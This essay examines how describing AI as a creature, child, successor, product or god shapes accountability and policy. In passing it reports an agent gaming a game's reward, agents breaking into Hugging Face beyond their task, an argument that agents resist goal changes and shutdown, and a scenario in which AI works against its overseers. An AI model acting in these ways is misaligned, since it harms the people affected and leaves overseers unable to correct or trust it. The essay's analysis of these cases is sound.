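When Air Canada denied liability for its chatbot's mistake, the tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission".

Describing AI as a creation makes that move easier. A creation has a maker, and people usually expect makers to answer for what they make. But creatures, children and successors also act for themselves, so a maker can use the same language to disclaim responsibility. People who call AI a creation disagree about control as much as people who call it a god do.

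In 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics that opened with Frankenstein's monster, the Golem and other artificial beings from stories. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons", who would themselves be responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the Commission never proposed such a law.

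A made-up example shows what worried the critics. A delivery robot has a fault that will cause €100,000 of damage and would cost its maker €50,000 to repair. A maker that has to pay for the damage will repair the fault. If the robot is liable instead, and the maker only has to put €10,000 into a fund for it, the maker saves €40,000 by not repairing the fault. Parliament also wanted compulsory insurance, which could give the maker a reason to repair the fault, because an insurer covering the full damage would charge the maker for the risk. But since the maker would then be paying anyway, it's hard to see what the robot's personhood would add.

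### A creature that people grew

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who co-founded Anthropic, described AI as a living thing in a speech in Berkeley in October 2025. He recalled that as a child he saw frightening shapes in his dark bedroom, then turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find that the creatures are real. In the text he published in his newsletter, *Import AI 431*, he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Clark, 2025). He wanted people to understand it, make peace with it and find a way to tame it.

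Clark is frightened of AI because something complicated happens inside the systems that nobody can fully explain or predict. He thinks of them as grown rather than made, because developers set up the right conditions and a system grows into something they couldn't have designed. He wasn't claiming that AI is conscious. In a note added to the speech, he says his fears and policy ideas would be the same whether the systems were self-aware or only acting as if they were.

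His best example is from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. They were training a program to get a high score in a boat-racing game. The boat kept driving in circles through a barrel that was worth a lot of points, bouncing off walls and setting itself on fire, and it never finished the race.

Nobody designed that behaviour, and the researchers discovered it by watching, so the example supports Clark's claim that training produces surprises. But people had chosen to reward the score instead of reaching the finish, and they could change the reward. Someone who hears only that a creature keeps setting itself on fire may not ask about the reward, which is the part an engineer can fix. Fixing such behaviour is harder in today's models, because developers often can't tell which part of a long training process produced it. The word "grown" fairly conveys that ignorance, but "creature"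 also suggests a separate will, which Clark's argument doesn't need.

He doesn't use the word to excuse AI companies. He tells the public to force them to share data about jobs, to monitor their platforms for harm to children and to users' mental health, and to publish details about systems that pursue the wrong goals. The law on dangerous animals supports this reasoning. In England and much of the United States, someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the harm it does even if she took every reasonable precaution. The law is this strict because tigers are unpredictable, so she can't use that unpredictability as a defense.

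David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, answered the speech by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when companies shape regulation in their own favour. Clark's evident sincerity doesn't disprove the charge, since a rule can favour a company whose founders believe in it. A better test is whom the rules would burden. The disclosures Clark asked for would expose Anthropic's own failures, though a large company can handle the paperwork more easily than a small one.

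### "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

In September 2026, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, US Vice President JD Vance drew a different conclusion from a similar image. On the *All-In Podcast*, he asked why the people at the frontier of AI were saying they had built Frankenstein and that the solution was "a one-world governance structure". NDTV quotes his answer: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." If it was too late for that, he said, they should build the defences.

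In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein is the scientist, and his creature has no name. He runs away from it on the night it comes to life, and it turns to violence after he and everyone else it meets have rejected it. The French philosopher Bruno Latour therefore argued that Frankenstein's crime was abandoning the creature, not making it. On Latour's reading, a maker who has already succeeded can't fulfil his duty by stopping. Vance partly acknowledges this when he demands defences.

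His distrust of companies that ask for rules is more specific than Sacks's. He says that everyone he knows describes Amodei as earnest, and he accepts that regulatory capture isn't the motive. He complains that Anthropic's newest models include a powerful hacking tool, while companies desperate to defend themselves against it can't get the defences. He thinks a developer in that position should look at its own conduct before asking the government for regulation.

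Vance is right that a company that believes its product is a monster has a duty to stop, even if no law requires it. But that duty doesn't make regulation unnecessary when several companies compete. Suppose two companies can each build a dangerous model. A company earns 10 if it builds alone and 4 if both build. Each model built also does 3 in expected damage to each company. The table shows one company's net payoff.

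| | Its rival stops | Its rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The company stops | 0 | −3 |
| The company builds | 7 | −2 |

Whatever its rival does, the company is better off building. The same is true for the rival, so both build and end up at −2, although both would have ended up at 0 if neither had built. If one company stops out of conscience, it halves the expected damage, which is worthwhile, but its rival earns 7 and can spend the money on a bigger model. A fine of more than 7 for building would make stopping the better choice for both.

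The result depends on who bears the damage. If each model cost each company 12 instead of 3, neither would want to build, and Vance's advice would be unnecessary. In practice, much of the harm falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face. A law making developers pay for that harm would work much like the fine, but it would also be a form of regulation.

Vance could rightly answer that a government can fine only companies within its reach. If the rival were in another country, the first company's country would face the same dilemma as the company. This is the best argument for the international agreements he mocks, although countries could agree on a few narrow rules without setting up a world government.

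His advice also leaves the developer to judge whether it is building a monster. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff saw what their agents were doing and decided they didn't need to stop the run. An outside inspector might have disagreed. As for the defences, a program that finds software flaws for a hospital's security team can find the same flaws for an attacker, so somebody has to decide who gets it. Vance has a fair point that the company selling the dangerous technology shouldn't make that decision alone.

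### Children and mothers

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind rather than an adult's, then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. He joked that one couldn't send "the creature" to school without the other children making fun of it. He also predicted that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

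Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, a document describing the character and values it wants Claude to have. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei similarly compared this document to a letter from a dead parent that the child opens on growing up. A developer who thinks this way will probably put more effort into a model's values than into a list of forbidden acts. This helps because nobody can list every situation an agent will meet.

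Parents are responsible for less of a child's behaviour as the child grows up. Someone who thinks of AI as a child may therefore expect to reduce supervision at some point, but nobody has settled what would show that a model was ready. Courts don't let parents declare a ten-year-old an adult, and there is a similar case against leaving that judgement to a developer that saves money by supervising less. The comparison also breaks down because a fault in training affects every copy of a model at once, not just one individual.

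Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI, reverses the roles. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that people won't be able to stay in charge of systems much cleverer than themselves by dominating them. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". He therefore proposed that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it cares about people even after it becomes more powerful than they are. He admitted that he didn't know how to do this technically.

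A baby influences its mother because she can hardly bear to ignore its crying. But it can't understand her plans, correct them, refuse them or stop her, so it has no practical control over her. Under Hinton's proposal, people might be safe and cared for but lose all four abilities. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, disagreed with his framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

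Hinton replies that a caring AI would want to go on caring. Most mothers wouldn't switch off their maternal instinct if they could, because they don't want their children to die. Soares and colleagues worried about the same mechanism, arguing that an agent has a reason to resist any change to its goals, but Hinton wants it to work in people's favour. The AI's resistance would protect the instinct against tampering if developers had got it exactly right, but it would protect a slightly wrong version just as firmly, such as an instinct to keep people safe by never letting them take a risk.

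### Successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec also thought of machines as children, but he expected them to inherit the world. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that they could displace people from existence fairly quickly. This alarmed him less than it did others, because he saw the machines as humanity's descendants, "ourselves in more potent form".

Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, holds a current version of this view. In 2023 he said people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". He argued on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in 2025 that no government or other body speaks for humanity as a whole, so there is no agreement on how the world should run. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend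 to gain resources and power over time. He thinks these points together make succession unavoidable, either to AI or to people enhanced by AI.

The first and last steps are the weakest. People rarely agree on how to run the world, but they have sometimes agreed on a narrow issue. Every member state of the United Nations joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The cleverest people also don't usually run countries or companies. They work for others who control the money, the law or the army. Far more intelligent systems might overcome such arrangements, but Sutton would need to explain how, and why people couldn't refuse to build them.

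Even if succession were certain, people wouldn't have to welcome it. Sutton suggests that they can choose to see AI as their offspring and be proud of it. Parents are usually content for their children to outlive them, but they don't expect their children to force them out of their home. The successor version is also the least helpful for deciding who is responsible for the result, because it ends with the makers handing over the power that anyone would need to hold them or the AI accountable.

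### Who decided?

The last version treats AI as a product. A manufacturer has to test its product and may have to pay if it causes a fire, but doesn't have to raise it or make peace with it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies this view to the wording of laws and contracts. It argues that AI systems may have many uses but are still "engineered products embedded in organizational decision chains".

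Its main objection is to sentences in which an AI system "decides" something. People choose the training data, the objective, the thresholds and the setting in which an organisation uses the result. If a law or a letter says that the system decided, a reader can't tell who made these choices, and responsibility looks less clear than it is. The machine then gets the blame, whereas in a moral crumple zone the nearest employee would. Either way, the organisation that made the choices gets less attention.

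At the benefits office, saying that the system decided could hide a manager's role. Suppose the office's agent scores the medical evidence in each claim from 0 to 100, and last month a manager raised the pass mark from 45 to 50 to save money. A claimant who scores 47 receives a letter saying "the system has decided to refuse your claim", and she might conclude that her evidence was poor. A better letter would say that the office refused her claim because it now requires 50 points and a named supplier's software gave her evidence 47. She would then know that a person had changed the pass mark and that she could question it.

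Brookings therefore wants laws to say that systems detect, classify, score or rank, and to keep "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal or material effects. An agency could name the contractor that runs a face-matching program, the developer that trained it, the data it learned from and the threshold for a match, instead of writing that "AI verifies identity". Such precision would also help buyers, who could test a system against a contract that states the lighting, the required accuracy and the tolerable error rate. A contract for a system that "sees an apple" is hard to enforce.

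The vocabulary suits a program that scores claims better than it suits a swarm of agents. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, and "classify" and "rank" don't describe what the agents did there. To explain the attack, METR's investigators had to describe what the agents were trying to find out. An investigator can say that an agent was looking for the scoring program and still say who gave the agent its tools and who left it running. Lawmakers have to identify those parties correctly, because only people and organisations can carry out the duties a law imposes.

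It is also uncertain how much the wording matters in practice. The research that Brookings cites shows that people readily treat computers as if they were people, but it does not show that judges or regulators lose track of who is liable. The tribunal in the Air Canada case had no trouble deciding who was liable. But Moffatt had to bring a case to get that answer, and a claimant who believes that a machine made the decision may never think of appealing. Brookings expects precise wording to improve results only "at the margin".

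### Microsoft's rule against seeming conscious

A company can also design a product in ways that encourage people to see it as a being. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the models it builds itself. The draft describes these models as subordinate and contained, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. They must not resist correction or shutdown, expand their own goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers. If a model can't complete a task without breaking a rule, it should fail the task, which the July agents did not do.

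Microsoft's draft code of conduct states that AI models aren't conscious and that developers shouldn't build them to imitate consciousness or to claim feelings, motivations or rights. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* quotes the code's rejection of legal personhood and of the idea that models "might deserve welfare". The article contrasts this with Anthropic's constitution, which describes it as "deeply uncertain" whether Claude could have sentience or moral status.

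In his essay *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, argues that language models copy the form of an inner life without having one. They learn from text in which people write "I decided", so they produce similar sentences. He worries that people can't help seeing such systems as sentient. He has used creation framing himself, and in a 2024 TED talk he suggested thinking of AI as "something like a new digital species".

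Suleyman is more certain than the evidence allows. His account of how a model learns to write "I decided" explains why its words are poor evidence of consciousness, but it doesn't show that the model isn't conscious. Training a model to deny that it is conscious, or to express uncertainty, won't help us find out whether it is, because it would give the trained answer either way. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* notes that there is no public evidence that Claude is conscious and that Microsoft competes with Anthropic.

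The rule can be sensible even if Suleyman is wrong about consciousness. A user who thinks her assistant suffers when she closes the chat window may hesitate to close it, and she may trust its advice too much. A company that needs customers to switch off a faulty system has good reason not to give it a pleading voice. Liability doesn't depend on consciousness either. The law treats companies as persons although they aren't conscious, and it holds owners liable for their dogs' bites although dogs probably are.

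Under the code, models should show reviewers their reasoning but shouldn't claim motivations, and these two aims may be hard to meet together. If a model in training writes "I want to find out how the scorer works", its overseers need to see that sentence, and training it not to write such things could remove a warning. Microsoft would have to separate what a model tells customers about itself from what it records while working.

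The draft was open for public comment for six weeks, and a revised version was due later in the year. Microsoft said it would use the code to train models only after the consultation, so when the draft was published there was no evidence of how well a model could follow it.

### Babel, idols and the Vatican

The Catholic Church teaches that God creates each human soul directly, so it has its own reasons to object when engineers talk about creating beings. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note comparing artificial and human intelligence. Pope Leo XIV followed in May 2026 with *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter.

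The encyclical uses the story of Babel. In the Book of Genesis, people who share one language set out to build a tower that reaches to heaven, to make a name for themselves. God confuses their speech, and they abandon the work and scatter. As a picture of AI, this is very different from Frankenstein, because the tower never wakes up or rebels. The trouble comes from what the builders want, so a reader who takes the story seriously will ask about the builders' aims rather than the tower's character.

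Idolatry is the worship of something people have made. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that AI may be more tempting than older idols because it can speak, or at least seems to. The Psalms mock those idols for having mouths that can't speak. The note calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity", since people design it, train it on human writing and keep it running. According to the note, people who look to AI as something greater than themselves are really worshipping humanity, and they become enslaved to their own work. The users who called Claude "Lord" come close to what the note describes.

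*Antiqua et Nova* is just as firm about responsibility. It says that, between a machine and a human being, "only the latter is truly a moral agent", because only a person makes free decisions and accepts the consequences. It recognises that systems which learn for themselves can reach results in ways nobody can reconstruct, which makes it harder to say who is to blame. It therefore requires someone to be accountable at every stage, from design to use. Neither the benefits office nor its supplier could meet that requirement by blaming the other.

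Leo also calls on people to "disarm" AI. The verb implies that people armed it and can take the weapons away. It applies most plainly to actual weapons. *Antiqua et Nova* had already repeated Pope Francis's call to ban lethal autonomous weapons and his statement that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

The note makes several other practical requests that people can support without believing in God. It calls for regulation to keep companies and other legal bodies accountable for how they use AI and for the consequences, with safeguards for transparency and privacy. It says that nobody should present an AI system as a person, and that doing so to defraud people is a grave wrong. It also warns against judging people by their data alone, and quotes Francis's view that algorithms mustn't exclude compassion, mercy or the hope that people can change. A benefits office could act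 on this by letting a caseworker reopen a refusal for reasons the agent has no field to record.

In 1950, Turing answered a religious argument that machines cannot think because thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gives to people but not to machines. He replied that this seemed to limit God's power, since God could presumably give a soul to anything he thought suitable. Turing argued that building such machines would no more usurp God's power than having children does. In both cases, people would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

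The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* suggests a reply. It describes human intelligence as belonging to the whole person, who has a body, lives among other people and seeks the truth. Performing a person's tasks doesn't show that a machine has any of this, so good test results aren't enough to infer a soul. This doesn't prove that God could never give a machine a soul, so the case for denying that AI is morally responsible is stronger for today's systems than for every possible system.

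A secular critic doesn't need to appeal to souls. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, someone is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A future AI system might meet both requirements, and if it did, it would be odd to deny that it was responsible just because it was a machine. But its responsibility wouldn't remove anyone else's. A van driver is clearly a moral agent, yet when he injures someone through carelessness at work, his employer usually has to pay damages as well.

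## Does godlike language hide the choices people have?

Critics say godlike language about AI hides choices that people still have. They usually make four claims at once: that the language makes advanced AI seem inevitable, draws attention away from harms AI already causes, gives authority to the companies that build it, and misdescribes the technology. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, an accurate forecast can leave people feeling they have no say, and an inaccurate description may do no harm if nobody acts on it.

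### Making AI seem inevitable

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that a prediction can help bring about what it predicts. Executives announce that machines more capable than people are coming whether anyone likes it or not. Investors put in money because the machines seem close, researchers take jobs where the money is, and governments delay regulation to avoid holding back their own companies. Other kinds of AI research lose staff and funding. O'Sullivan calls this process "the manufacture of inevitability".

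Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes Sam Altman as saying that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return.

For *Creating certainty where there is none* (2025), Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat read 31 prominent texts about AI, most from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen were by enthusiasts, ten by people who feared a catastrophe and five by critics of both, while three presented several views. Enthusiasts and catastrophists both described a single, fast-approaching future and wanted people to act at once. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues think this urgency fits badly with democracy, because parliaments and public debate need time.

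A forecast doesn't have to hide people's choices. A city's planners may expect traffic to grow by 30 per cent unless somebody builds a tram line, and publish the figure because they want the tram. If the forecast left out the tram, residents couldn't tell from it that they had a choice. O'Sullivan's complaint is fair against forecasts that leave out what people could do to change the result, but less fair against forecasters who simply expect people not to do it.

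He also points out that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. That record is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that today's forecasts are wrong. If money can make a prediction come true, as he argues, forecasters who see the money arriving have better evidence than their predecessors did.

### Drawing attention from present harms

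O'Sullivan writes that in Amazon's warehouses, handheld devices set workers' routes and monitor their bathroom breaks, and the system automatically fires people who fall behind. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at child abuse and sexual violence all day so that AI can learn to filter it out. He thinks ordinary politics could address these problems, but talk of superintelligence makes the remedies look quaint. Someone who expects all jobs to disappear may see little point in improving them.

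Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, similarly warns against building rules around "a future fantasy". In the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* cites a poll by a professional association of AI researchers in which 77 per cent preferred prioritising AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The poll predates the events of 2026, and it concerns what researchers want to build, so it does not measure what politicians neglect.

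The claim depends on attention being scarce. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that when politicians and the public give attention to one possible future, they have less for other futures and for present problems. That is plausible, but only experiments can show whether godlike language uses up attention in this way.

O'Sullivan's legal evidence is mixed. He notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination but made its toughest demands on the makers of very large models. Yet concern about future systems didn't keep measures on those other issues out of the order. President Trump revoked the whole order, including those measures, in January 2025.

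Some rules also serve both purposes. A law requiring organisations to report serious AI incidents could cover an agent that breaks into another company and one that wrongly refuses a thousand disability claims.

### Giving authority to the builders

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." The science writer Philip Ball complained in *Prospect* that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from.

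Ball thinks the public has learned to assume that the people who make AI know best what it will do. He sees less difference than others do between those who promise wonders and those who predict extinction, because both say the technology is enormously powerful. Journalists ignore critics or present them only as sceptics. The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, wants "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the companies' power.

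O'Sullivan describes how a company can use a warning to its own advantage. The company says that AI could destroy humanity and that somebody less careful will build it anyway, so the safest course is for the company to build it first. Doing so requires a lot of money and few interruptions from regulators. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that companies have made the expected transformation of society central to their pitch to investors.

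Numbers can add to a speaker's authority too. Bareis and colleagues found many calculated probabilities in the academic papers they reviewed. One paper suggested that one kind of AI system could reduce the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures look objective and make their authors seem like experts who can calculate the future.

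Coxon only partly fits this claim. People listened to him because he had worked at the companies, but he told them to trust those companies less. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses some of the most frightening language, and it wants governments to stop the builders.

In O'Sullivan's best-documented example, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the board members who had opposed him resigned. He won the dispute because of Microsoft's money and the threat of mass resignations, not because of talk of saving humanity. The episode is therefore better evidence that builders and their funders have power than that godlike language gave it to them.

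### Misdescribing the technology

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling AI "superhuman". Superman is more than human because he loves and grieves as we do and can also fly. Cheetahs and aeroplanes are faster than any runner, but nobody calls them superhuman. Vallor argues that AI systems feel nothing and have no sense of their place in the world, so solving problems faster doesn't make them more than human.

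At a conference in 2023, Vallor put this to Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, who had been warning of superhuman systems. He replied, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks". Vallor points out that Colossus, a British wartime computer, already outperformed people at codebreaking. Outperforming people at many tasks makes a machine superhuman only if being human consists of completing tasks. She worries that people who accept this idea of being human will come to value themselves and one another by their output.

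Her argument applies to the benefits office. The agent may be superhuman on its first day if a manager defines a caseworker's job as closing claims, but not if the job includes noticing that a frightened claimant has stopped opening her letters. Someone who hears only that the agent is superhuman won't think to question the manager's choice of definition.

Mueller finds more basic mistakes. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) summarises an earlier version of his argument, in which he rejects the idea that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's. He also thinks people wrongly attribute human-like goals and a wish to survive to machines, and expect too much from superior calculating power. His point about survival is weaker than it looks, because Soares and colleagues' argument about shutdown doesn't rely on machines wishing to survive.

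Critics can also misdescribe AI. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues relied on tests of GPT-4 and other models of its time to argue that AI has trouble with anything far from its training data. Ball wrote that AI's real successes came from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But in September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal language model had produced a new result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had worked on the underlying problem for decades, so a model that could only repeat its training data would not have produced this result.

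Bareis and colleagues make a criticism that doesn't depend on how capable AI is. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed the chips, data centres, money and politics that AI depends on, and most treated AI as an agent that simply keeps improving. That view leaves out many of the places where people could intervene, because a government can license a data centre but has no obvious way to regulate a mind that grows by itself. The review doesn't cover policy reports, many of which do discuss chips, so the finding applies only to academic papers.

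### Farrell's argument

Political scientist Henry Farrell brought several of these complaints together in September 2026 in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He starts from the idea that people debate AI largely through metaphors. A metaphor always leaves information out, as a map does. The London Underground map leaves out distances, which helps someone changing trains but misleads someone deciding whether to walk.

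He also argues that the metaphor of the machine god has taken over American debate about AI policy. People who want to slow AI down take their ideas from Yudkowsky. Many who want to speed it up draw on Nick Land, a British philosopher who welcomes runaway technology and capitalism. The technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose are making a podcast called "Machine Gods".

Farrell says that once people accept that a god is coming, the only question that seems to matter is whether it will bring paradise or destroy humanity. People could still decide who owns the AI systems and who pays for their mistakes, but fewer would think to discuss those choices.

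Farrell then considers the possibility that he is wrong about AI. He names three propositions that would together make a worrying machine god likely:

- *p1*: greater than human intelligence is possible.
- *p2*: high intelligence is effectively impossible without strong intentionality, which here seems to mean having purposes of one's own.
- *p3*: today's AI designs lead to a true general superintelligence.

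He rates *p1* extremely high but *p2* and *p3* very low, so he considers the product of all three very low. He doesn't give numbers, but made-up ones show how much the product depends on *p2* and *p3*.

| | *p1* | *p2* | *p3* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who shares Farrell's doubts | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 0.01 |
| Someone who thinks *p2* and *p3* slightly likelier than not | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.6 | about 0.34 |

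The two people agree completely about *p1*, but one arrives at a probability 36 times as high as the other's. Multiplying also assumes that the propositions are independent, and Farrell calls them somewhat related. If *p2* and *p3* were always true or false together, the doubter's result would be about 0.1 instead of 0.01. Bareis and colleagues' warning about numbers applies here too, because all three probabilities are guesses and so is their product.

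Farrell's conclusion doesn't depend on the product being low. He wants people to use several descriptions of AI at once, and he says openly that he has an interest in one of them. If the product is 0.34, there is about a two in three chance that the machine-god description is wrong in some important way, so a government that planned only for a machine god would be taking a large risk. If it is 0.01, ignoring the danger completely would still be foolish, just as it would be foolish to ignore a 1 per cent chance that a dam will collapse on the people below it.

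### Does loss of control need strong intentionality?

The weakest part of the calculation is *p2*. But even if it is false, and a system can be highly intelligent without having any purposes, developers could still build intelligent systems that pursue goals. They have good commercial reasons to, because customers want agents that keep working on a job until it is finished. Rejecting *p2* therefore removes one reason to expect purposeful machines, but it doesn't show that nobody will make them.

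People can also lose control of a system that has no purposes in any strong sense. Soares and colleagues' agent only has to rank outcomes and look for actions that lead to the higher-ranked ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were searching for information about a scoring program, and the damage would have been the same whether or not they wanted anything as a person does. At the benefits office, caseworkers who have four minutes per claim lose control of decisions even if the agent only fills in forms.

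Dropping *p2* from the calculation raises the doubter's result from about 0.01 to about 0.1, and the other person's from 0.34 to 0.57. Some kinds of failure don't require even *p3*, since the July agents weren't superintelligent. At best, Farrell's product estimates the chance of one scenario, in which today's designs lead to a superintelligence with a will of its own.

Strong intentionality would still affect how bad a failure could get. An agent that stops looking once it understands a scoring program does limited damage, but it would be much harder to recover from one that pursued its own aims for years, across many tasks, while hiding from its overseers.

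Farrell could reasonably welcome all this. If people can lose control of systems that are neither gods nor wilful, anyone who watches only for a god will overlook them. His calculation understates the danger of losing control, but the reason it does supports his complaint about the metaphor.

### AI as a social and cultural technology

Farrell's alternative comes from a 2025 *Science* article he wrote with Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. They describe large AI models as a social and cultural technology, a way for people to use information that other people have gathered. Writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies are older examples. A price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a government form reduces a person's life to a few boxes. A language model similarly produces a rough summary of an enormous amount of human writing.

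On this view, the benefits agent resembles a very elaborate paper form. An official would want to know who made the past decisions the agent learned from, which kinds of claimant those decisions treated badly, and how a claimant can object to the category she was put in. The description also draws attention to policies on paying and crediting people whose work trains the models, and on who controls the summaries everyone else relies on. Societies developed editors, copyright and new libel laws to deal with the effects of printing, and AI may need new institutions too.

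Farrell's example is an essay by the mathematician Nestor Guillen, who wrote most of it in August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes announcement. Many mathematicians thought such a result from a language model would be a nightmare, but Guillen argued that they should take shared pride in it. People have always had to deal with more information than one person can handle, so they process it together, and mathematics is one way they do this.

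He also noted a dispute that someone waiting for a god might overlook. Tristan Buckmaster announced a related result with Levent Alpöge the day before OpenAI's announcement, and he accused OpenAI of serious misconduct. Whether or not the accusation is true, mathematicians and their universities can make rules about credit and conduct.

### AI as normal technology

The other well-known alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should stay in control of, and that it will probably change society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

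Inventing better AI methods is different from building useful products, and organisations take longer still to learn to use those products. Factory owners gained little from electricity at first, because they had to redesign their buildings and train their workers before electric motors made much difference. Hospitals and public offices have further reasons to go slowly, including safety rules and the consequences of mistakes. Each delay gives somebody a chance to decide how to use the technology.

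Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means making society better able to limit and recover from harm, whoever causes it. Governments could require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defences against cyberattacks. An organisation could give each agent only the access it needs, which might have helped in July. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few licensed companies, because this concentrates power and leaves society fragile if the technology leaks.

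This description can hide options too. Someone who expects decades of gradual change has less reason to prepare for a sudden jump in capability, or to write an emergency plan for halting training. Adoption can also be fast. The software company that He and colleagues studied doubled its output of code changes within ten months, in an industry with few safety rules to slow adoption.

Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with Daniel Kokotajlo and some of his colleagues. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is known for predicting a very fast transition. Both sides accepted that AI was still a normal technology and that it would stop being one if companies soon built and deployed a strong form of AGI. They also agreed that people shouldn't yet give AI control of critical systems, and that governments should learn more about what AI companies are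 doing. People with opposite expectations can therefore support many of the same measures.

### Replies from those who expect a machine god

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about quantum computing, thinks the godlike description now fits the evidence. In a passage that Farrell quotes, he agrees that talk of AI doom sounds like an apocalyptic religion and that Yudkowsky resembles a prophet. But he says people no longer have to take the prophecy on trust, because they are being asked to believe "only in the front-page news". He compares accepting the coming machine god after it has solved Navier–Stokes to accepting Jesus after he has come back to earth, and calls it "the epistemic bare minimum".

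An AI forecast can sound religious and still be true, so its religious tone is not a good reason to dismiss it. If the forecast is accurate, warning people about it gives them more choices, as a storm warning does.

But solving Navier–Stokes is evidence of great ability in mathematics, where a model needs no laboratory and experts can check its proof. It is weaker evidence of godlike power outside mathematics, where the obstacles Amodei described, such as slow experiments, still apply. Aaronson also leaves room for choice, since he says our lives will depend partly on whether people succeed in directing AI's power. Farrell objects that this one question draws attention away from others, and being right about the mathematics doesn't answer that objection.

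Kokotajlo's forecasts offer a different reply because they include decisions made by people. *AI 2027*, which he and several co-authors published in April 2025, follows an American AI company until its staff find evidence that its best system is working against them. The story then splits, and in both versions a small committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. AI eventually kills nearly everyone in the ending where they continue, and people survive in the one where they slow down.

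The later *AI 2040* describes a future in which people delay AI's development and tame it. According to Farrell, who finds neither scenario convincing, people end up with gods as servants and start spreading to nearby galaxies. Even in his hostile summary, the outcome depends on a specific policy, "mutual assured compute destruction". The phrase echoes nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return, but here the target would be computing power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore do consider what governments could do and the hardware involved.

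In these forecasts, however, very few people make the choices. A small committee votes, and great powers threaten each other's data centres. Caseworkers and claimants can do little in either forecast except live with the result. Godlike language can therefore draw attention to some options, such as an agreement to slow down, while hiding others.

### The opposite mistakes

Playing down AI's abilities can hide options as effectively as exaggerating them. A minister who thinks of AI as fancy autocomplete has no reason to pay for tests of whether an agent can escape its restrictions, or to ask a supplier how quickly it could shut the agent down. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff underestimated their agents.

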